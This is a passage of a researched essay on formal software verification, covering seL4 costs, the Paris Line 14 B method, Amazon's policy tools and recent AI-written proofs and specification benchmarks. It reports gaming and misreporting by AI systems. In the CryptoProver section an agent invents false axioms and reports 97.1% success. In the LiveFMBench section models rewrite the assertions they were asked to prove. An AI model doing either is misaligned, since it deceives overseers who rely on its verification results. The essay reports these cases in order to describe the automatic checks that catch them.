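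Changes to the code add to the cost of verification. Klein and colleagues report that one change to less than 5% of seL4's code forced the team to rework 17% of the proof, although other changes required much less rework. This is a good reason to verify a slowly changing kernel before an online shop that changes every week, even if both have perfect specifications.

### Who wanted the proofs

Intel began verifying its arithmetic just after losing $475 million on the Pentium. Security customers paid for much of the other work. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes Galois as a 110-person contract research shop focused on security and reliability. DARPA funded the project that put seL4 on Boeing's helicopter, and hired attackers to test the result. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers could not break out of an onboard Linux virtual machine even when they started with full control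 of it. The same attackers had succeeded against the original versions of the project's vehicles.

Klein and colleagues also concluded that verifying seL4 cost less than full high-assurance certification. A proof could therefore save money for customers who needed that level of assurance, but most other customers would have paid five times as much as they needed to.

The people who would benefit from verified software are sometimes not the ones who would pay for it. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that a verified OpenSSL would help all its users, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers. Verified programs also don't always find users. The verified compiler CompCert can produce slower code than other compilers because nobody has verified some of the aggressive optimisations they use.

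Demand cannot be the whole explanation either. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have strong reasons to want correct software, but Wayne says most people who work on such software don't use formal methods. In one aviation success, a tool called Astrée proved fully automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, according to Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) in *Verification and Formal Methods*. Freedom from run-time errors is a form of crash freedom, which needs almost no specification.

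The best evidence that specification was the main obstacle is that Galois could not specify PDF satisfactorily, even with several years of DARPA funding. There was also demand, because PDF readers are an obvious target for attackers.

### Why longer specifications cost more to prove

Three studies, based largely on the seL4 proofs, suggest that specification and cost are closely linked, which makes them harder to separate as obstacles.

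Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that seL4 system calls with longer specifications tended to have longer C implementations. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found that the effort a proof took was roughly proportional to its length.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, connected statements with proofs. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (proved statements, most of them steps towards a larger theorem) from seL4 and two other projects. They measured a statement by the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions behind those definitions. They measured its proof in lines, including the proofs of any other lemmas from the same project that it relied on. Proof size grew with the square of statement size. For the invariants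 of seL4's abstract specification, Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives the fitted curve

proof lines ≈ 0.04325n² − 4.399n + 100.4

where n is the size of the statement. A statement with n = 400 needs about 5,300 lines of proof, and one with n = 800 needs about 24,300. Doubling the statement makes the proof more than four times as long.

Invariants are a plausible reason, because every kernel operation must preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, there are 100 things to prove. Doubling both numbers raises the total to 400.

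The fit is much better when n counts only the definitions that the proof actually uses. The last two columns of the table give R², the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for:

| Proof | Lemmas | Coefficient of n² | R², counting all definitions | R², counting only those used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.043 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| seL4 first refinement | 4,143 | 0.017 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
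| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.0060 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.0079 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| JinjaThreads (a model of a Java-like language) | 5,215 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| SAT solver (a program that solves logical formulas) | 481 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

(The coefficients are for the version that counts only definitions used.)

Nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is finished, so the better-fitting measure cannot predict costs. The coefficients differ by a factor of almost 700 between projects. Each proof's length includes the lemmas beneath it, so the same lines count towards many of the 15,018 data points, which are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent proofs would be. Klein and colleagues cite a wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments, in which the square relationship fitted well in only about 50, though the best fits were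 mostly software proofs. The relationship can't hold for mathematics in general, because Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state and took over 350 years to prove.

microkerneldude (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, shows how much projects vary. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has 1,400 lines of specification and 95,000 lines of proof. SeKVM, which verifies software for running virtual machines, has a slightly longer specification, at 1,700 lines, but only 24,000 lines of proof. Heiser argues that comparing proof length with code length is meaningless, because the same code needs a longer proof when the specification demands more. For example, proving that a sorting function also keeps the right numbers takes more work than proving that its output is in order.

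Putting the three studies together suggests that effort grows with the square of code size. A Strange Attractor uses this to extrapolate from seL4's 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. On that basis, 100,000 lines would take 10² × 20 = 2,000 person-years. This is probably too pessimistic for software that divides neatly into parts. If S is the size of the whole specification and engineers can split it into k independent modules of equal size, the total effort is proportional to

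k × (S/k)² = S²/k

so ten modules would cut the work to a tenth. In practice the modules' specifications add up to more than the original, and somebody has to prove that the modules work together. Heiser doubts that splitting would help seL4 much, because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else.

If proof effort grows even roughly with the square of specification length, it is hard to tell why people verified one system before another. Suppose one program has a 50-line specification and another has a 5,000-line one. If specification is the main obstacle, we would expect people to verify the program with the shorter specification first, because that specification is easier to write. We would expect the same order if cost is the main obstacle, because the proof for the other program could take up to 10,000 times as much work.

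### The driverless metro in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, and its safety software came from a technique called the B method. Developers start with an abstract model, which has variables, operations and an invariant. A toy train might have the invariant

moving ⇒ doors closed

"Open the doors" may run only when the train is stationary, and "depart" only when the doors are closed. For each operation, a tool generates a proof obligation to show that if the invariant is true beforehand, it is still true afterwards. The developers then refine the model in steps, each with more obligations, until they can translate it directly into code.

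*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that the software for line 14 needed over 110,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada code. Nobody found a bug in it after the proof, in testing or in operation. A mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved all but 8.1% of them automatically, and people proved the rest in 7.1 person-months.

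That is about ten times as much code as seL4, for a small fraction of the manual proof effort. The comparison makes the metro project look easier than it was, because the 7.1 months exclude the work of writing the models, and the developers verified only properties that mattered for safety. According to slides published by Atelier B (2001), the tool used for the proofs, the metro's operator, RATP, also restricted the method to sequential code that nothing can interrupt and excluded real-time behaviour. Even so, anyone extrapolating from seL4 would have judged the project infeasible.

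The engineers had to build the specification, since no published standard defined what this line's software should do. RATP promoted and supported the method. According to the timeline in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), RATP had turned to formal methods when computers first took over safety-critical jobs, starting with the SACEM train protection system. Later customers also benefited. Leuschel (2024) says in *Programming in B* that Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, and that a system from its competitor Alstom, also developed with B, runs on around 100.

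Certification rules cannot explain the use of formal methods on line 14. The European standard EN 50128 now recommends them for the most critical railway software, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says that this recommendation resulted from successes like line 14. It also cites a European rail project's cost-benefit analysis, which projected benefits of about five times the costs.

Line 14 therefore contradicts the idea that verification needs a ready-made specification. But RATP had an advantage over the makers of PDF readers because, as the sole operator, it could settle any open question about how its trains should behave.

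### Access policies and cloud services at Amazon

Amazon's cloud customers write policies that control who may use their data, and a mistake can expose private files to the whole internet. Amazon built a tool, Zelkova, that translates these policies into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. Policy P is no more permissive than policy Q if, for every request r,

P allows r ⇒ Q allows r

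If Q allows only requests from inside the company, any outside request that P allows is a counterexample.

Amazon first had to give its policy language a formal meaning. A solver could then answer questions such as "can strangers read this?" without anyone writing a proof by hand, and the same question suited almost every customer. Amazon paid for the work once and could spread the cost over an enormous number of policies.

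With Cedar, a newer policy language it released in 2023, Amazon could choose rules that were easy to specify. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. Amazon's engineers model Cedar in Lean, prove properties of the model, and test the production code against it.

Amazon's engineers have also used TLA+, a language for describing designs, to model cloud services and search for sequences of events that break them. No standard defines what such a service should do. Wayne shows that even the requirement "all messages are logged" leaves a logging system's designer to decide whether each message should appear exactly once, whether the system can lose it later, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through. Amazon had to make decisions like these itself, and it paid for the work because it runs the services.

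Amazon kept the cost of formal verification down by checking designs rather than every line of code. According to A Strange Attractor, its engineers found that verification forced them to think more clearly about design and gave them the confidence to try aggressive optimisations. So a partial specification can be useful even for a system that nobody could specify in full, although checking the design doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements it.

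### What practitioners blame

Woodcock and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys of formal methods in industry, mostly from the 1990s. The usual complaints were that nobody had shown the methods to be worth the money, that there was no accepted way to estimate costs, and that the tools were not robust enough. One study of 12 industrial projects found that support from regulators was an important motive. In a 1993 survey, most responses described work that concentrated on specification rather than verification, so these respondents could evidently write formal specifications but mostly did not go on to proof.

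This supports the cost explanation, with the large caveat that such surveys mainly reach people who have used formal methods. A team that could not specify its product would probably never have started using them. Woodcock and colleagues describe their sample of 54 projects as highly biased because they chose projects known to have used these methods.

More recent complaints are harder to classify. Chiari (2025) notes that many people consider formal methods incompatible with rapid, iterative development, although Microsoft, Facebook, Huawei and Amazon have brought them into their general software work. Frequent changes make a specification hard to settle and proofs expensive to maintain. For old software, the programming language may lack a formal definition. A Strange Attractor gives the example of COBOL, still common in banks and governments, which exists in many incompatible versions.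 Researchers tried to formalise it in the 1990s and said their work applied to only 40% of the language.

### Which version of the argument survives

Cost, not specification, was the main obstacle to verifying compilers and microkernels. They can be specified, but few have proofs, and those few had customers or research funders willing to pay for the work.

A weaker claim still holds. Before anyone can prove functional correctness, somebody has to decide what the system should do and write it down briefly enough to keep the proof affordable. The specification need not exist beforehand, since RATP and Amazon both had theirs built. But they had the authority to settle disputed cases and could limit what they set out to prove. The PDF effort had funding but no such authority, and a browser or a payroll system has many more cases to settle. The sharp fall in the cost of proof since 2025 should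 therefore help with verifying GCC much more than with verifying Chrome.

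## How much cheaper has AI made proofs?

Three people spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in Signal. In 2026 an AI system wrote a new proof of the same library in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model usage. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the AI started from specifications that people had already written. But several other projects from the same year also show that proofs have become much cheaper.

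### Propose, reject, retry

Language models often produce text that looks right but is wrong. In most kinds of work, a person has to find the mistakes, but a proof checker finds every invalid step automatically. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof one of the best uses for language models for this reason. An AI agent works in a loop:

1. The agent writes a proof, or part of one.
2. The checker accepts it or reports where it failed.
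3. The agent revises the proof, perhaps by adding a lemma or changing a loop invariant, and tries again.

Nobody has to read the failed attempts, so a model that is usually wrong can still be useful if it is eventually right.

The models also had to improve. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps when it was new, but needed a person to manage the project. By September 2026, Claude could work largely on its own for 11 days and produce the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The theorem takes one line to state, so mathematicians could easily check that Claude had proved the right statement.

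### When an agent invents its own axioms

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, the system that verified curve25519-dalek using Claude Code and the automatic verifier Verus. In an early trial that went badly wrong, the researchers removed every proof from the human-verified version of the library, leaving 1,178 gaps. After running for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of what Verus had to check.

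An audit found that 11 of the agent's proofs relied on axioms it had made up, and all but one of these axioms were false. The false axioms described a result without specifying where it came from. For example, an axiom might state that r = (a × b) mod p for *any* number r, when it should apply only if r is the output of the multiplication routine. Assuming this lets anyone "prove" the routine correct whatever it does. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in other parts of the library.

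The agent's instructions forbade both kinds of failure, but nothing enforced them. A third rule, that the agent must not change the specification it was proving, had an automatic check, and the agent followed it in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other rules. CryptoProver now has eight checks, including one that stops the agent from copying the original proof out of the project's version history. When they restarted the same model with an empty context, it found and proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

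In the 11.4-hour run, the agent received a contract for each public function, stating what the function requires and guarantees, and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. It could not change the contracts or the library. It wrote everything else, including the specifications for internal helper functions. It could not make the overall task easier by giving a helper a specification that was too weak, because the proofs of the functions that used the helper would fail.

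The original five months probably included much of the work of writing the contracts and definitions, which CryptoProver was given. The people who wrote them had also shown that the contracts were provable. If their proof was public when the model was trained, it may have been in the training data. That last concern doesn't apply to CryptoProver's second result, because nobody had previously verified the library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. People wrote its specification from the published standard. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

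### Microsoft's cryptography, from standard to proof

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified part of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Their tool, Aeneas, translates Rust programs into Lean. Rust restricts which part of a program may change a piece of data. This lets Aeneas leave pointers and memory out of the translation, so nobody has to reason about them in the proof.

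A simplified function from the ML-KEM algorithm shows how they divide the work between people and AI. It reduces a number modulo 3,329 without dividing:

quotient = (x × 1,290,168) / 2³², rounded down

result = x − quotient × 3,329

For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671. The theorem is

if x < 2 × 3,329, then reduce(x) finishes without an error and returns x mod 3,329

A reviewer has to read that line and decide whether it is the right thing to prove. The proof must also show that the multiplications do not overflow and the subtraction does not go below zero, but the reviewer can ignore how it does so because Lean checks the proof.

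The specifications of whole algorithms come from standards published by NIST and the internet standards body IETF. Ho and colleagues copy the standard's pseudocode into Lean almost line by line, even where a different form would make the proof easier, so that people can compare the two. AI agents help with this. The team then runs the specification on official test inputs and proves some of the mathematical claims in the standard, such as the limit on how often ML-KEM fails to decrypt a message.

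Ho and colleagues' project has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. The first part they verified, ML-KEM's routine for multiplying polynomials quickly, took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, implement and verify another algorithm, and people then spent a few days reviewing it. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain from these times because some of the saving comes from improvements to their tools, Aeneas and Lean, over the same period.

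They verified code that Microsoft already uses, in which they found minor flaws, and new code that they do not consider ready for use. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the translation into Lean are correct, and they do not cover leaks through timing.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal methods company, on much more varied software. The two companies used Claude to verify compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software.

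A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of a library. For an image library, it might treat the bytes as an image file and try to open it. The fuzzer runs the test again and again with different bytes and reports any crash. Anthropic and Theorem kept the test but replaced the inputs that a fuzzer happens to try with all inputs up to a certain size:

for every input d smaller than 64 MB, test(d) exits normally

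Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests exit normally, which amounts to crash freedom, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs.

The translation from test to theorem is automatic because whoever wrote the fuzz tests had already decided which functions to call and how. Each theorem has the same gaps as its test, and no theorem covers a function that the fuzz tests never call. An image library that opened every file as a blank square would satisfy the theorem unless the test included an assertion about the picture. Some fuzz tests could give stronger theorems. If a test compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that nothing has changed, the theorem would guarantee this for every input.

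Smith (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) adds that a binary with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, or about 33 lines per instruction. While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. Fuzzing can miss such a bug for years if only a few unusual inputs trigger it, but even one such input makes the theorem false.

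OpenNET also reports a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, meets its published standard. This is a stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash, and again the specification already existed.

The proofs cover RISC-V binaries running in a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. If the proof uncovers a mistake in the source code, fixing it helps everyone, but the guarantee applies only to the RISC-V version.

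### Signal's compiled code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, proves more ambitious properties of a single program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used it on libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol. The proofs cover the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as a conversation goes on. They establish four properties:

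- The handshake keeps its key secret.
- Each side can tell who it is talking to.
- An attacker who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages (forward secrecy).
- After such a theft, later messages become secret again once the two sides have exchanged new keys (post-compromise security).

The last property is about a conversation's temporary keys, so it is consistent with the known weakness that someone who steals a long-term key can start a separate session in its owner's name.

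In a four-week project, DeepMind's researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The specifications include an attacker, in both symbolic and computational models. Agents then wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean verified it against the approved specification. According to the announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the agents next audited the proof and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review again.

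Chaudhuri and colleagues put the proof at about 6.5 million lines. The short web description of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), has "over three million", but the announcement's own text has over six million. A reader of Schneier's blog, who estimated that a paperback has 10,000 lines, wondered who would read it all. Nobody has to read the proof, which would fill 650 such paperbacks, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a model of the ARM processor's instructions. Those lines are more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification.

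*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is reassuring, since a vacuous specification would have let both bugs through, but two known bugs are a small sample.

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Project Everest attempted something similar for its own TLS implementation but did not finish.

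The proofs cover only part of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small program that uses the library to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation as outside the proof. So a weak source of random numbers could still make Signal's keys easy to guess.

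### An ordinary x86 program

Zellic, a security company, is trying to bring proofs about compiled code to the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program, from launch to exit. The project began in mid-September 2026, and Zellic published this first result on 30 October. The team used AI models under expert guidance to build both the proofs and a model of the processor.

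x86 has a much more complex instruction set than RISC-V. The usual C library on Linux, glibc, makes things harder, since it does a lot of work before the programmer's own code begins. This includes comparing strings. The string comparison routine in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions on RISC-V. The one that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps.

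The theorem is that every run that reaches "main", where the programmer's code begins, ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash in glibc's start-up code, but it limits what the program can print before one. It also assumes a particular processor model, that requests to Linux for memory always succeed, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Zellic's model covers only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in. The researchers chose the program and the property to show that their method works, so the result is better evidence about x86 proofs than about the security of everyday software.

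### A verified zlib

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes another proof about zlib. A general-purpose AI, with no special training in proof, converted the C library to Lean and ran its tests. It then proved that for every compression level and all data under 1 GB,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This is again the inverse specification, which doesn't cover file size or damaged files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes how its author later fuzzed the verified program and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. Lean programs need this software to run, and the theorem assumes it is correct.

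### Where the specifications came from

| Project | What it proves | Origin of the specification | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver (curve25519-dalek) | Functional correctness | Contracts and definitions supplied to the agent | 11.4 hours, $467 |
| SymCrypt with Aeneas | Functional correctness and no run-time errors | NIST and IETF standards | 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 of Rust |
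| Anthropic and Theorem | Crash freedom for 239 fuzz tests | Existing fuzz tests | 180 million lines of proof |
| AlphaProof Code | Secrecy, authentication and recovery from theft | Signal's security goals, which models and experts formalised | 6.5 million lines of Lean, four weeks |
| Zellic | Every run that reaches "main" ends as specified | The researchers, for a demonstration | First result after about six weeks |
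| lean-zip | Decompression undoes compression | Inverse property | All data under 1 GB |

None of the six projects had to invent a specification from unclear intent. AlphaProof Code came closest, because somebody had to decide exactly what the attacker may steal and when. But Signal publishes its protocol, and cryptographers had already spent years defining and analysing the relevant properties, including secrecy.

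*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told an AI model to formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. No standard defines what such a toolkit should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. They say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to the formal model and specification that the AI wrote.

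The researchers mostly chose software that already had a specification, so these projects aren't evidence that AI can't specify messier software. Within a few months of proofs becoming easy to produce, researchers had verified more cryptography and compression software and had proved a general property of many libraries at once. Galois had predicted much the same order in its essay.

### How big is the saving?

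Line counts exaggerate how much cheaper AI has made proofs. The seL4 team wrote the 165,000 lines of its two refinement proofs in 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, AlphaProof Code's proof would have taken over 430 person-years, but a human team would have written a shorter one. People look for short arguments because writing is slow, and a proof about individual machine instructions is naturally longer than one about C or Rust. AI-written proofs about source code are not unusually long. The SymCrypt development is about 14 times as long as its Rust code, while Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

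Comparisons of time are more useful:

| Work | By hand or mostly by hand | With AI | Why the comparison is rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek | Three people for five months | 11.4 hours, $467 | The AI started with contracts and a trusted library |
| One part of SymCrypt, then whole algorithms | About six months | About a week, plus a few days of review | The tools improved and the tasks differ |

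For curve25519-dalek, even if writing the contracts and the trusted library had taken four of the five months, the remaining three person-months of proof would have cost far more than $467 in wages. The SymCrypt figures suggest a drop from about 26 weeks to one or two. For well-specified cryptographic code, the human effort of proof seems to have fallen at least tenfold. There is much less evidence for kernels or compilers, because none of these projects repeated a proof like seL4's, in which almost every part depends on every other.

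Some teams have used the effort AI saves to prove stronger guarantees. A proof about a binary is longer than one about source code, but it doesn't require trusting the compiler. The seL4 proofs were extended to the binary only in a later project, whereas Anthropic, DeepMind and Zellic all worked on machine instructions from the start. Leip argues that the extra length hardly matters when no person has to read the proof.

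### What still costs money

Someone still has to write a model of the processor the code runs on. Anthropic and Theorem worked with RISC-V, which is much easier to model than the processors most people use. Zellic had to build an x86 model, and its theorem still applies to only one type of processor. AI can help write such models, and a finished model can serve many programs, but a mistake in it can invalidate every proof that relies on it. Ho and colleagues copied the behaviour of special processor instructions from the manufacturers' documents and had to trust the result. One Ethereum Foundation project uses the official Sail model of RISC-V instead of writing its own. Its list of what must still be trusted includes the tools that translate that model and the code being verified into Lean.

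Review has become a larger share of the work. When an agent spends a week on a SymCrypt algorithm and people spend a few days checking the specification and theorems, a faster agent would shorten only the week. Faster agents also wouldn't shorten people's review of the 26,000 trusted lines of AlphaProof Code. AI can highlight suspicious parts, but if people read only what it highlights, they are trusting it to notice its own mistakes. DeepMind's experts avoided this for the specifications by reviewing all of them.

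Computing costs have gone up, because agents make a great many attempts where a person would plan. Sun and colleagues spent a total of nearly $2,000 on their early trial, its repairs and the final run. That is cheap compared with wages, although it excludes the time they took to build CryptoProver. Proofs of binaries may also need frequent repair, because a new version of the compiler can rearrange the instructions even when the source code has not changed. The old proof then does not cover the new binary.

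## Can AI write the specification?

AI models are now very good at proving statements that somebody else has written. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed four models with perfect scores on its formal mathematics problems. Researchers have also measured how well models write such statements, but they use "specification generation" for three different tasks.

### Annotating, describing and stating intent

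Suppose a program goes through a list of ages and counts the adults. It should count everyone aged 18 or over, but the programmer wrote "age > 18" instead of "age ≥ 18". An AI model could help with verification in three ways:

- Annotating means adding the internal facts a verifier needs to find a proof. Somebody has already stated what the program must return, and the model supplies, for example, the loop invariant that the count is right for the part of the list read so far.
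- Describing means reading the code and writing down what it does: result = number of ages greater than 18.
- Stating intent means working from what people want: result = number of ages of at least 18.

The description matches what the program does, so a proof that the program meets it will succeed. For the ages 17, 18 and 30, the program returns 1, as the description requires, although the right answer is 2. If somebody later corrects the code, the old proof will fail and the verifier will report an error in a correct program. If the specification had stated the intent, the proof would have failed at the start, revealing the bug.

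The verifier rejects a false invariant, and running the code can show that a description of its behavior is wrong. To find a mistake in a statement of intent, somebody has to compare the statement with what people want.

### Annotations

VeriFast is a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much annotation it needs, using a 16-line C function that adds a number to the end of a linked list. The contract takes two lines and requires only that if the input is a list without loops, the output is too, so a function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy it. The proof needs another 34 lines, which tell VeriFast, for instance, when to expand the definition of a list and fold it up again.

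Fan and colleagues gave three models 303 C functions. Each function came in three versions: one with a plain-language description, one with a formal contract and one with a fuller contract. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results overall, ranging from 24.6% for plain language to 39.9% for the fullest contracts. About 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of tool, such as its syntax, rather than faulty logic.

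In the plain-language version, the models had to express the intent as a contract as well as write the annotations. They wrote a contract weaker than intended in 114 of 909 cases, but when they were given a formal contract, they weakened it in only 2 of 1,818.

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 630 C programs. Each program contains an assertion, and the model must add the annotations that the verifier Frama-C needs to prove it. The team based 360 of the programs on material from a 2025 competition to reduce the chance that models had seen it in training. With direct prompting, DeepSeek-R1 did best on these 360, succeeding on 15.7% at the first attempt and 47.5% within 32 attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 57.5% as part of an agent that used Frama-C's feedback over five rounds.

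Some models succeeded by changing what they were asked to prove. In one program, the assertion was that every element of an array is 0. The code could store a 1 only at positions beyond 16 million, and the array had fewer than 100,000 elements. Instead of using these facts, the model rewrote the assertion to allow a 1 at those positions, and Frama-C accepted the result. When Xu and colleagues excluded outputs that altered the program or the assertion, success rates fell by about 20%. They detected these changes by automatically comparing the outputs with the original file, so the problem is easy to prevent if someone has already written the assertion.

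### Describing a real system

Etcd is a database that clusters of servers use to share their settings. To keep its copies consistent, it uses Raft, a published protocol that lets servers agree on a single sequence of changes even when some of them fail. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, a team reports asking Claude to write a TLA+ specification of Etcd's version of Raft. The result passed the syntax check, ran in the model checker and looked polished, but it was the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little about Etcd. Checking it would have repeated work on the published protocol and could not have found a bug in Etcd's own code.

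Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark that can tell the difference. It covers eleven systems, from locks of about 200 lines to the 5,360 lines with which the coordination service ZooKeeper elects a leader. An AI model receives the source code and writes a TLA+ description, which goes through four tests:

1. Is the syntax valid?
2. Does the description run without errors?
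3. Does it agree with recordings of the real system?
4. Does it satisfy safety and progress properties that the benchmark supplies?

In the current version of the third test, a tool cuts each recording into steps, each made up of an action and the states before and after it. The model checker then tests whether the description allows each step.

Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper failed this test in two ways. During an election, each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. If server 2 votes for A and then for B, server 1 keeps only the vote for B. The description kept both votes, a common pattern in textbooks, so a count could include votes that servers had already replaced. Servers in the description also ignored messages from a later round of voting, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then processes the message. The description therefore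 allowed states ZooKeeper never enters and ruled out states it reaches in every election.

SIGOPS published results for 11 models in May 2026. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, which had been a serious obstacle in 2025, when Cheng and colleagues reported that many descriptions failed the syntax test. The leading models averaged about 46% on agreement with the real code and about 41% on the supplied properties, although Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on the properties.

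The 46% is for models working without the tools of a coding agent. Specula, a later agent specialised in TLA+, gets full marks for both agreement and properties. However, its developers also run the benchmark, and recordings can test only the code that ran. Even so, AI agents seem able to describe code well, because they can keep comparing the description with the system.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a description of this kind may not capture the requirements. If Etcd has a bug, an accurate description includes it, and the model checker will detect it only if someone has written a property that the bug violates. In SysMoBench, people chose those properties in advance.

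### Starting from plain language

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, came closer to measuring whether models can state intent. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked AI agents to write a specification for the verifier Verus, without a program. A simple illustration asks for the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. There are at least four ways to get this wrong:

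| Mistake in the specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | Rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], which is a valid input |
| Does not require the array to be sorted | Accepts [3, 2, 3] |
| Makes no provision for −1 | Rejects the right answer when k is 24 and the array is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Accepts any position where k occurs | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the answer is 1 |

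The researchers ran each specification on the official Codeforces tests and on "hacks", which are inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict every time. With a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their failures were due to syntax errors.

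Specifying a problem was often harder for the models than solving it. Of 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified wrongly, Agarwal and colleagues found that it could write a correct Python program for 153. Its specifications were also often too weak. About a quarter of those that accepted everything they should also accepted something wrong. A successful proof doesn't reveal this kind of mistake, because an incorrect program can still meet the specification.

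The intent behind a contest problem is easy to specify. A computer judges the answers, so the organisers have to define the input and output precisely, without ambiguous terms such as "bought" in a rule about refunds. The 77.8% therefore measures how well a model can translate intent that somebody has already settled, and none of these benchmarks tests whether it can find out what a shop wants.

### How far to trust the scores

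Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report much lower scores. They gave models a description and working Python code for each of 164 short problems and asked for specifications in Rocq. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems.

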